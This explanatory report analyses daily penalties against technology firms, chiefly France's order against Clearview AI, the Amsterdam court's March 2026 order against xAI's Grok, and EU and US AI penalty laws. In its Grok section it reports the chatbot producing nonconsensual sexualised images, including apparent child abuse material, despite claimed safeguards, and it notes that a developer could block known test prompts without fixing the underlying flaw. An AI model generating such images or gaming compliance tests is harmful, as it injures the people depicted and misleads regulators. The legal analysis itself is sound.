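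The new EU rules, which apply from 2 April 2027, will make emergency orders like Norway's easier to adopt. The lead authority will have 15 months to draft a decision, or up to 27 in a complex case. If it misses the extended deadline, another authority that has warned of the need to protect people's rights can take temporary measures in its own country. Norway wants to apply the rules from the same date. Unless Norway also amends section 29, Datatilsynet will be able to issue such orders more easily but will still have no daily penalty to enforce them.

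## France's daily penalty against Clearview AI

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, told Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, to delete its data on people in France or pay €100,000 a day. The CNIL had the legal power to impose this penalty, whereas Norway's penalty against Meta failed because the regulator lacked that power. Clearview disobeyed the CNIL and does not appear to have paid anything.

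### What Clearview's system does

Clearview's software searches the public internet for pictures of faces and copies them from social networks, news articles, blogs, company staff pages and YouTube videos. From each face it calculates a template, a set of numbers that describes the face closely enough to find other pictures of the same person. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger, for instance from a security camera, and the system returns matching photographs with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages often lead to the person's name or social media account.

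Clearview's database held more than 20 billion images of children and adults in 2022, according to the CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2022-019 du 17 octobre 2022*. By May 2025 it held more than 60 billion, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*.

### The order of October 2022

The CNIL began investigating in 2020, after people complained that Clearview made it hard to see or delete their data. One woman had to send seven letters and wait more than four months for an answer, which was incomplete. In November 2021 the CNIL gave Clearview two months to comply with the GDPR. The company did not answer, ignored two reminders and sent nobody to the hearing.

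On 17 October 2022 the CNIL's restricted committee, which decides on sanctions, fined Clearview €20 million. It found that the company had no legal basis for its database, because Clearview had not asked for consent and its commercial interests did not justify such a serious intrusion into people's privacy. The committee ordered the company to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it already had. Clearview had two months from receiving the decision to send proof that it had complied. After that it would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, with no cap on the total.

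The committee set the highest daily rate French law allows. It considered the gravity of the violation, what the company could afford, and the violation's indirect contribution to the company's profits, which EPA's BEN model leaves out. The committee did not publish a calculation, and Clearview had not disclosed its revenue.

A rough estimate suggests the rate was high enough. The committee cited press reports that valued Clearview at €130 million in early 2021. The estimate assumes that obeying would have destroyed the whole business, which probably overstates the cost of deleting one country's facial data. At a return of 10% a year, keeping a €130 million business earns its owners about €35,600 a day. Under the repair condition, Clearview should have obeyed if it saw more than a 36% chance of having to pay. Its silence suggests it thought the chance was much smaller.

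### How 52 days became a debt

Under a French order, a company owes the daily penalty only after the restricted committee makes a second decision, in which it finds that the company disobeyed and sets the sum due. French lawyers call this step liquidation. It lets a company that complied late or in part say so before it owes anything. The regulator must act again to charge for later days.

The committee took this step on 13 April 2023 and set the sum at €5.2 million, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), which reproduces the CNIL's announcement. The committee did not have to prove that French faces were still in the database, because the order had required Clearview to send proof of compliance and none had arrived. The Clean Air Act's presumption that a violation continues similarly puts the burden of proof on the company.

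Clearview owed the new sum for disobeying the order, and would have owed it even if it had paid the €20 million fine on time. Some news reports, including one in Fortune (2024), wrongly described it as a punishment for not paying that fine.

At €100,000 a day, €5.2 million covers 52 days, which is how TechCrunch interpreted the sum in an article reposted as Zerotech Blog's *Clearview fined again in France for failing to comply with privacy orders* (2023). The CNIL did not say in its announcement which days the committee counted. If Clearview received the decision on 20 October 2022, when the CNIL published it, the penalty started around 20 December and the 52 days ended around 10 February. On that timeline, about 114 days had passed by 13 April, which would have cost Clearview €11.4 million at the full rate. The committee may have stopped counting when its staff closed the file for the hearing,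 or it may have counted every day at a lower rate.

The CNIL does not seem to have set a second sum for Clearview to pay, although its order did not end the penalty after 52 days. If Clearview never complied, the total at the full rate would have reached about €145 million by early December 2026, more than the press had said the company was worth. But the CNIL would need a new decision for each further demand, and it had little to gain from making demands that Clearview would probably ignore.

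### Whether European law applies

Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, responded to the 2022 fine by saying the company had no clients or presence in France and was not subject to the GDPR, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. But the GDPR also covers companies outside the EU if their use of data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people inside it. The CNIL reasoned that a Clearview search result is a behavioural profile because it combines photographs and web pages from different parts of a person's life. Anyone who repeats the search later can see how the profile has changed.

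Clearview had four months to challenge the decision before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, but seems not to have done so. It has contested the same question of jurisdiction in the United Kingdom, whose privacy law derives from the GDPR. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice, but a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction.

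A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, as the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains. It held that Clearview's work relates to monitoring people in the UK and that selling to foreign police and governments does not exempt it. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and the notice were justified, but Clearview obtained permission to appeal first.

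The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three disputed points, based on submissions by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour. Privacy International argues that the appeal fails if it does. If it does not, the judges have to consider whether Clearview's work relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether the law exempts that work because the customers are foreign states.

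The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Its judgment will not bind the CNIL, although the judges are interpreting the EU regulation as well as the British version. A victory would strengthen Clearview's argument in other countries, but France would find it no easier to collect if the company lost.

### The Dutch decision

In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it too had combined a fine with a penalty for continuing the violation.

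| | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | €20 million | €30.5 million |
| Penalty for continuing | €100,000 a day | Up to €5.1 million in total |
| Cap on that penalty | None | €5.1 million |
| Clearview's response | Sent no proof of compliance | Did not object to the decision |

The Dutch penalty was capped at €5.1 million, about a sixth of the €30.5 million fine. At the French daily rate, Clearview would have reached that cap in 51 days. A company willing to ignore the fine was unlikely to obey because of the added penalty.

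Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) reports that Clearview can no longer appeal against the Dutch fine because it did not object. Clearview's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, nevertheless called the decision "unenforceable". Clearview expected that the Dutch authority could not collect the fine, so unlike Meta, it did not need to win an appeal. The p in the repair condition must therefore also include the chance of collection.

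### What makes a foreign penalty collectable

The simplest way to collect is to seize something the company owns in the country, such as money in a bank account, but Clearview has no office in the EU. Vlačihová adds that the company has not appointed the EU representative the GDPR requires, and that the Greek authority, which also fined it €20 million, could not deliver its decision.

Clearview's lack of an EU office had helped the CNIL at the start, because no other country's authority took the lead in the way Ireland's does for Meta. But it also left the CNIL with no obvious assets to seize.

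A state can also collect a penalty through a company's local customers, since a court can often order them to pay the state what they owe the company. But Clearview told the Dutch authority that it served only intelligence and investigative services outside the EU. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach* reports that the authority has warned that Dutch organisations may not use the service. Clearview should therefore have no Dutch customers in future either.

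An article in CPO Magazine argues that the fines still serve a purpose because they make it increasingly expensive for Clearview to set up in the EU. This is plausible, since a European office would put assets within reach of authorities to which Clearview owes tens of millions of euros. But the company can copy photos of Europeans' faces without entering the European market, so keeping it out does little for the people in the database.

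A regulator could also ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the fine. This is unlikely to work in the United States, where courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties. The model laws that most states have adopted for recognising foreign money judgments exclude fines.

The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could fine Clearview's managers personally. It considers directors liable if they know about a violation, have the authority to stop it, and consciously let it continue, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. The authority does not appear to have announced a result.

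In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that executives could face prison. The GDPR lets each country create criminal penalties for privacy offences, and Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. Executives would be at most risk if they travelled to Europe. A complaint is only a request for prosecutors to investigate, and there is no public sign that they have brought charges.

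Personal liability could succeed where company fines have failed, because a manager who wants to visit Europe would risk punishment there. But it is much harsher than a daily penalty, and prosecutors would have to prove what each manager knew and decided.

AFP reported in SecurityWeek in May 2023 that Clearview had not paid the €20 million French fine. The CNIL's announcement that month did not mention payment. According to CyberInsider, noyb said in its 2025 complaint that outside the UK Clearview had neither paid its fines nor stopped using Europeans' data. Noyb is Clearview's opponent, but no European authority seems to have reported receiving any money or proof of deletion since.

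### Whether anyone could check the deletion

If Clearview had told the CNIL that it had deleted the faces of people in France, the claim would have been hard to check. Ton-That argued that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether someone is a French citizen. The order applied to people in France regardless of citizenship, but a face doesn't show where someone lives either.

Clearview also stores the address of the web page where it found each image, and sometimes the location recorded by the camera. It could use this information to delete images from French websites and images taken in France. But this would miss a photograph of a Lyon resident on an American conference website, and delete a photograph of a Japanese tourist taken in Paris.

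The CNIL could test the deletion by searching for the faces of volunteers, chosen at random from residents of France who have public photographs online. One match would prove that the deletion was incomplete. If it searched for 300 people and found none, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such residents were still searchable.

The test would need Clearview's cooperation, because the company sells access mainly to police and other government agencies. Volunteers could instead use their GDPR right to request their own data, but then Clearview would control the evidence. Even an honest search could not show whether Clearview had deleted the images and templates or only hidden the French results. An inspector would have to examine its servers and backups to find out.

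Deletion may also not be permanent. Clearview's software keeps collecting images, so a person whose data has been deleted can reappear in the database when the software finds a new photograph of them. To recognise and block that photograph automatically, Clearview would have to keep a template of the face it was supposed to delete. A regulator that imposes a daily penalty would therefore need to repeat the test or require new proof of deletion from the company at regular intervals.

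*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument in the British case that an order to delete data could end its business. If the company cannot separate one country's faces from the rest, it could be sure of deleting them all only by erasing the whole database. A regulator could avoid demanding this by accepting a small error, for instance by requiring that searches find fewer than 1% of the volunteers. Both sides would then know what Clearview had to achieve for the daily penalty to stop.

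## The Dutch order against Grok: €100,000 a day

In March 2026 a judge in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from undressing people in photographs. xAI owes €100,000 for each day it fails to comply. The judge allowed no margin of error, although a regulator could allow Clearview a small one when it deletes faces. xAI had argued that its safeguards worked, but also that no safeguard can work every time. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*, this was the first binding order by a European court against an AI image generator over sexual images made without consent.

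Grok is built into the social network X. Both xAI and X have belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026.

### From launch to order in three months

Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit any image on the network. Many used it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed a sample of the images and estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

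The companies responded in stages, according to the judgment of the Amsterdam District Court (2026). They said that around 4 January xAI had strengthened its filters against sexual images of children. Around 9 January they limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Two days later, The Guardian reported that Grok could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis. The companies said they had tightened the limits worldwide by 20 January.

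On 4 February Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, demanded that the companies stop Grok from making such images. It received no answer at first. Offlimits thought regulators were moving too slowly, so on 19 February it applied for summary proceedings, in which a judge can issue a provisional order without a full trial.

The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed such images. The two sides met on 9 March. Later that day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video, and Grok did not check whether the person had consented. The judge heard the case on 12 March and issued the order on 26 March.

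The order came 50 days after the demand letter. By comparison, the European Commission took two years to fine X €120 million in an earlier case about its blue checkmarks and other matters, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing.

### What the order forbids

The order binds three companies.

| Company | What it must not do |
|---|---|
| xAI, in California | Generate or distribute sexual images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, or make, distribute or possess child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands |
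| X Corp., in Texas, which runs X outside Europe | Offer Grok on X while Grok breaks the ban on undressing people |
| X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, which runs X in Europe | Offer Grok on X while Grok breaks either ban |

Each company must also explain to Offlimits in writing how it has complied. It owes €100,000 for each full or partial day on which it breaks its ban or has not sent the explanation, up to €10 million, which it would reach after 100 days.

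The judgment sets a separate €10 million cap for each of the three companies, so together they could owe €30 million. News reports such as The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) gave the cap as €10 million in total. If Grok digitally undresses someone who lives in the Netherlands, each company can owe €100,000 for that day, for a total of €300,000. The two X companies can avoid their share by removing Grok from X.

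The judge did not set a cure period. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) describes the ban as immediate, and an appeal would not have suspended it. Under Dutch law, the penalty can start only once a bailiff delivers the judgment to the company. If delivery took a few days, companies that never complied would have reached their caps in early July 2026.

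The ban on undressing real people rests on the GDPR, because Grok uses their personal data without consent. The ban on child sexual abuse material rests instead on the general duty of care in Dutch law, because such material can show people who do not exist. The companies objected that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI is the right party to prevent the images because it controls what Grok can do, whether or not it is liable for them. The same reasoning could apply to many other AI flaws, since harmful outputs often begin with a user's request.

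The order protects only people who live in the Netherlands. But users anywhere can upload photographs of Dutch residents, and Grok, like Clearview, cannot recognise them as such, so xAI would have to apply the same limits everywhere to be sure of complying. Offlimits (2026), the foundation's statement on the ruling, argues that the ban applies worldwide because Grok does not check where people live. That is largely right about the practical effect, though xAI would not owe the penalty if Grok undressed someone who lives in Belgium.

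The companies would pay Offlimits, whereas Meta and Clearview would have paid the state. The payments would give Offlimits money for further tests, but also a financial interest in finding failures. The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines Grok nudification* called the penalties damages, but Offlimits did not claim damages, and the companies owe nothing if they obey the order.

### Whether the penalty is large enough

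At the time of the ruling, €100,000 was worth $115,350, according to The Star's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* (2026). SpaceX's AI business, which includes Grok, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, or about $9.1 million a day. If each of the three companies owed the penalty, the total would be 3.8% of that daily revenue.

Revenue rose to $2.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Part of the increase probably came from computing capacity that SpaceX began renting to the AI company Anthropic in May, so the first quarter is a better guide to what Grok and X earn.

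SpaceX does not publish how much it gains from delay, and its revenue does not measure that gain. Image editing may have helped sell subscriptions after the companies limited it to paying users, although Offlimits said in March that it still worked with a free account.

The €30 million cap could easily be too low. At a return of 10% a year, €30 million would yield about €8,200 a day forever. If the companies together gained more than that by never fixing the flaw, paying the full €30 million would be cheaper for them than fixing it, even if they were certain to have to pay. A gain of €8,200 a day is only about 0.1% of the AI business's average daily revenue in the first quarter.

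Offlimits had asked for €100,000 a day, and the judge granted that amount and set the cap, but did not explain how the €100,000 relates to the companies' profits or to the harm. The judge found a penalty necessary because the companies had answered late and kept denying a problem that the evidence suggested was real. If the penalties reach the cap, the ban still applies, and Offlimits could ask a court for a new penalty.

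Offlimits would probably find the penalty easier to collect than the CNIL did with Clearview, because one of the three companies is in Dublin. Under EU rules, though, Ireland would enforce it only after a Dutch court had fixed the final amount.

A government could also target SpaceX's other businesses. SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus that Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, its satellite internet service, in 2024 over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not own at the time. A Dutch creditor could not normally seize one company's property for another's debt, but the Brazilian case shows that a government can sometimes put pressure on the whole group.

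### The argument over perfect compliance

The companies told the judge that their safeguards made it impossible to generate child sexual abuse material with Grok, but also that it was technically impossible to guarantee 100% compliance. The judge saw this contradiction as a reason to doubt the safeguards. The judge added that the companies would owe no penalty if they really made the illegal images impossible to generate, as they claimed (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026, official Dutch text).

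This answer works well against the claim that the safeguards are perfect. A company that believes this has little to fear from the penalty, so its objection suggests that it expects some failures. But the answer does not address the claim that perfection is impossible. If no filter can block every request, a company could do excellent work and still owe €100,000 a day.

How often the penalty would apply depends on whether one illegal image in a day is enough to trigger it. The order bans generating such images at all and sets no minimum number, so on a literal reading one is enough.

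Suppose users ask Grok 10,000 times a day for a banned image of someone in the Netherlands, and each request has the same small chance of getting past the filter. The table shows the daily penalty xAI alone could expect to owe before it reached the cap. The last column assumes that Offlimits makes 100 test requests a day and can prove a breach only through those tests.

| Requests that get past the filter | Illegal images a day | Expected penalty if Offlimits finds every breach | Expected penalty if Offlimits makes 100 tests a day |
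|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | €100,000 | €9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | €63,000 | €1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | €9,500 | €100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | €1,000 | €10 |

If Offlimits finds every breach, xAI saves nothing by cutting the number of illegal images from 1,000 a day to 10, although that would spare many victims. It saves money only by making the filter almost perfect or removing the feature. If Offlimits does only limited testing, each improvement to the filter saves xAI money, because Offlimits finds breaches less often. But the expected penalty then becomes very small while Grok is still producing several illegal images a day.

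Real requests are less regular than this. Once a user finds a gap in the filter, others can use it too, so failures may come in clusters. Offlimits can also find illegal images without testing, for instance when a victim reports one.

The companies are probably right that no filter can block every harmful request to a system that accepts free-form text and photographs. But the judge did not order them to use a filter, and xAI could instead stop Grok from editing photographs of people altogether. Users would then also lose harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photograph.

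Even that might not rule out a breach. An image generator may be able to depict a famous Dutch person from a name alone, and child sexual abuse material need not show a real person. The only sure way to comply with both bans may be to stop generating images of people. The judge's promise that the companies would owe nothing is therefore correct, but to benefit from it they might have to stop generating many legal images too.

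Whether this is reasonable depends on what people lose when a company removes a feature. Undressing someone in an image without their consent is a serious harm, and people can manage without an image editor. A similar order against false medical advice would be much harder to justify, because a chatbot that answers medical questions will sometimes be wrong, and the only sure way to comply would be to stop answering them.

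Under article 611d of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a court can cancel, suspend or reduce a penalty if the company cannot comply. A company meets this condition if it would be unreasonable to expect more effort and care than it has shown. A developer with a very good filter could therefore ask a court to excuse a rare failure. But the developer has to make the request, and the court might answer that the developer could have switched the feature off.

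### Who has to prove a breach

At the hearing, Offlimits had to show only that there were good reasons to doubt the companies' safeguards, and the companies had not shown that the safeguards worked. The court did not say in its judgment who must prove a later breach. Dutch law normally requires a party that claims money to prove the facts behind the claim, so Offlimits would probably have to prove the breach.

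Dutch law lets Offlimits send a bailiff to collect on the basis of the original order, at least within the Netherlands, whereas the CNIL needed a second decision before Clearview owed anything. To stop the collection, the companies would have to go to court, where Offlimits would have to show that they had broken the ban.

A test in which Grok produced an illegal image would be evidence for only one day. To collect the full €10 million from xAI for illegal images, Offlimits would need evidence for 100 days or have to persuade a court that the flaw had continued between tests. A presumption that violations continue, like the one in the Clean Air Act, would help Offlimits, but the Dutch order does not include one.

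Offlimits would also have to show that the person in the image lives in the Netherlands and did not consent. This makes testing difficult, because the company can argue that volunteers consented if they let Grok undress them in an image, and testing on people who have not agreed arguably wrongs them. In March the judge relied partly on the fact that Grok did not check for consent, but a court might require more before making a company pay.

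Testing for child sexual abuse material is harder still, because producing it is illegal. The companies said that, for this reason, they had not tested requests that mentioned under-age people. The judge replied that they then could not be so certain that Grok would refuse. This criticism is fair, but the companies have no obvious lawful way to prove that the filter works.

Offlimits submitted images of a fictional young person. The judge could not establish whether the person was a minor or whether the images were illegal, but still counted them as a reason to doubt the safeguards. Offlimits would probably need clearer evidence to collect a penalty for such borderline images, because Dutch courts usually apply a broad ban only to conduct that clearly breaks it.

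The companies tried Offlimits' requests themselves and said that Grok on X refused them, but the judge was not convinced. An image generator can respond differently to the same request, so a later refusal does not disprove an earlier failure. The companies may have blocked those particular requests after Offlimits sent them examples on 11 March. They had also said their new safeguards covered X and the Grok website, without mentioning the separate Grok app.

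On 9 March the companies asked Offlimits for the account and version of Grok used in its tests, the exact requests, the dates and the results. A developer needs such details to investigate a flaw. But if a tester shares every request, the developer can block those requests without fixing the underlying flaw. Offlimits would therefore benefit from keeping some of its tests secret.

The duty to explain compliance in writing is much easier to enforce. If a company sends nothing, Offlimits can prove the breach without testing Grok, much as the CNIL relied on Clearview's silence. The outcome is less clear if a company sends a vague letter, because the judge found the companies' earlier explanations insufficient but did not specify what a sufficient one would contain.

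### What happened after the order

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of an appeal, of any sum that Offlimits claimed or the companies paid, or of an independent test of whether Grok complies with the order. The companies' written explanations do not seem to be public either. xAI may have complied, Offlimits may have lacked proof of a breach, or they may have settled privately.

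Under Dutch law, each day's penalty expires six months after that day unless the claimant takes a formal step to preserve the claim. If Offlimits has not done so, it can no longer collect for any day before early June.

The significant legal cases listed in SpaceX's first-quarter accounts include American lawsuits over Grok's images and two other Dutch cases, but not the Offlimits order. At the end of March the company had set aside $399 million for probable losses from all its litigation. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, reported a figure of more than $350 million in August. Neither sum shows what SpaceX expected to pay Offlimits, if anything.

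There is some evidence that Grok's problems continued. In June the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). InternetUA's *ШІ Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that some of the material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it, and that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that xAI's new limits worked.

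The reports make it harder to believe that the January safeguards had solved the problem, but they do not prove that xAI broke the Dutch order. The order protects people who live in the Netherlands, and the reports do not mention any Dutch residents. Some of the images may also have been made before the order.

X had restricted Grok by September, according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*, which cites investigations by The New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. Users were still posting child abuse material on X, but the order covers what Grok produces and does not require X to remove everything its users upload.

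### Other pressures on xAI

The Dutch order cannot have caused the restrictions of January 2026, because the companies introduced them before Offlimits sent its demand. They also came before 26 January, when the European Commission announced that it would investigate whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The public outcry is the most likely cause, although the companies may also have been trying to avoid an investigation.

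The Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which also allows periodic penalty payments. That investigation was still open when the Dutch judge ruled. The investigation covers how X manages risks across the EU, so it could lead to much broader changes than an order about people in one country.

xAI also had reasons outside the EU to change Grok. In April 2026 the Reuters journalists Satter, Wang and Dastin reported investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and France. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its draft prospectus warned that the inquiries could cost it access to some markets. For a company of its size, losing a market could easily cost more than the €30 million at stake in Amsterdam.

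xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI-generated fake nude images. A federal judge let the ban stay in force while the case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026). If xAI did not appeal against the Dutch order, it may have considered that order less costly or harder to overturn than the Minnesota ban.

The EU has since banned "nudification" tools, which use AI to undress people without their consent. The ban is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Parliament had voted for the ban by 569 to 45 earlier on the day of the judgment, and EU governments had already proposed one, so the Dutch order did not cause the ban.

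Welingelichte Kringen's *Meldingen van AI-naaktbeelden vertienvoudigd* (2026) reports that the Netherlands cannot yet enforce the ban itself. GeenStijl's *Uitkleedapps voor deepfakes vanaf vandaag VERBODEN, 'maar handhaving nog onmogelijk'* (2026) quotes the broadcaster RTL Nieuws as saying that the EU's AI Office will supervise large technology and AI companies, while national authorities will supervise companies in their own countries. The Dutch authorities first need an implementing law, which RTL expects in 2027. The AI Office would probably be responsible for xAI, so the Dutch delay matters more for small local apps than for Grok.

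If xAI changed Grok between March and December, the order might have been one reason, but so might the investigations, the lawsuits, the share sale or the coming EU ban. A change that applied only to Dutch users, or that came within days of the judgment, would be better evidence that the order worked. A letter to Offlimits describing safeguards that xAI had not already introduced in January would also be better evidence.

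## Laws and bills that would charge AI developers by the day or by repetition

The Amsterdam judge set xAI's daily penalty under the ordinary Dutch rules for court orders, which apply only when someone sues. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written penalties specifically for AI developers. Several would grow by the day, but most would punish a company for withholding information or releasing a model without permission, and few for leaving a known flaw unfixed.

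The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT or Gemini, and for AI systems, the products companies build on them, such as chatbots. The Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms. In the United States, three states have passed relevant laws and Congress has several proposals. Many of these laws and proposals cover only "frontier" models, the most capable ones. The table compares the penalties as of early December 2026.

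| Law or bill | Who is covered | What triggers the penalty | Cure period | Daily rate | Escalation and cap | Who enforces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Developers of general-purpose models | Breaking the model rules, or refusing information, access or a required measure | None fixed | None | Fine of up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
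| EU AI Act, systems | Companies that build a system on their own model; AI in the largest platforms | Disobeying an order or breaking a binding commitment | Set in each decision | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No escalation, no cap | European Commission | In force |
| Digital Services Act | Largest platforms and search engines | Disobeying an order or breaking a binding commitment | Set in each decision | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No escalation, no cap | European Commission | In force |
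| Schatz–Warner bill | Developers of advanced AI | Breaking a new board's standards | None reported | Up to $250,000 per violation | None reported | Board in the Commerce Department | Blocked in the Senate |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Staying out of federal testing, or releasing a model without it | None | At least $1 million | No escalation, no cap | Energy Department runs the tests | In committee |
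| Secure AI Development Act | Providers of frontier models | Releasing a model without government testing | 7 days after notice | At least $100,000 | None reported | US Attorney General | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Breaking safety or audit rules | None reported | Up to $1 million | None reported | Federal government | Discussion draft |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | None | None | Up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general | In force |
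| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Mainly missing reports and false statements | None | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Texas AI law | Developers and deployers of AI systems | Certain intentional harmful uses | 60 days after notice | $2,000 to $40,000 | No escalation, no cap | State attorney general | In force |

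### The EU's daily penalty covers chatbots but not models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

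The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Refusing to hand over information is enough for a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

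The Commission can use these powers against safety flaws as well as missing paperwork. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could spread widely and seriously affect, for example, public health or safety. If a developer left such a risk in place, the Commission could order a repair and fine the developer for refusing. But Article 101 of the Act, which covers these fines, does not provide for periodic penalty payments, so the fine would not grow while the developer delayed.

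Withdrawing the model would be a much stronger threat, because the developer would lose all its European revenue from the model every day until it fixed the flaw. But withdrawal would also cut off every customer who relies on the model, so a developer may reasonably doubt that the Commission would do it unless the danger were grave.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act to add daily penalties for AI systems. *Article 75c* of the Act lets the AI Office use these penalties to make a company submit to an inspection, supply information, keep a binding commitment or carry out a repair. The penalties apply only to systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, and AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine.

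Draft procedural rules that the Commission published on 12 October limit daily penalties to the same group of systems, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. A developer can therefore owe a daily penalty for a chatbot it runs on its own model, such as ChatGPT, but not for breaking the rules on models. Grok is covered on two grounds, because it runs on xAI's model and is part of X. A developer that only licenses its model to other companies cannot owe a daily penalty.

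Even for chatbots, the penalty can enforce only the duties the law imposes on them. The AI Act's most detailed safety rules are for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An ordinary chatbot mostly has to avoid a short list of banned practices and tell people they are talking to a machine. The ban on nudification tools comes closest to requiring developers to repair a persistent flaw, because it covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make nudified images and lack adequate safeguards.

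The AI Office might have another way to act against a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Article 75c lets it use daily penalties to enforce corrective action under the EU's market surveillance regulation, which allows authorities to act when a product endangers its users' health or safety. Lawmakers wrote that regulation mainly with physical goods in mind, and a developer would probably argue that it does not cover a chatbot's answers.

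The 5% limit is clumsily worded. Read literally, it could allow a penalty of 5% of a company's annual turnover for each day, which would add up to a full year's revenue in 20 days. The sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover, as in the Digital Services Act. At that rate, daily penalties would take 219 days to add up to a fine of 3% of annual turnover.

Before the AI Office can penalize a company for leaving a flaw unrepaired, it also normally has to send the company preliminary findings, consider the reply, decide that the company broke the law and give it a reasonable period to comply. The company gains nothing by dragging out the case, because the AI Office has five years to impose a penalty and, for a continuing breach, the five years begin only when the breach ends. The October draft would let any of six investigative steps restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. The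 Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

### The Digital Services Act and the fine on X

The AI Act's daily penalty closely resembles one the Commission already had. Article 76 of the Digital Services Act allows periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of a platform's average daily worldwide turnover. The Commission's investigation into how X managed Grok's risks could therefore lead to a daily penalty even without the AI Act.

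The Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three violations: X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was behind an account, its archive of advertisements was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. None of these concerned Grok, but the case shows how long it takes to reach a daily penalty.

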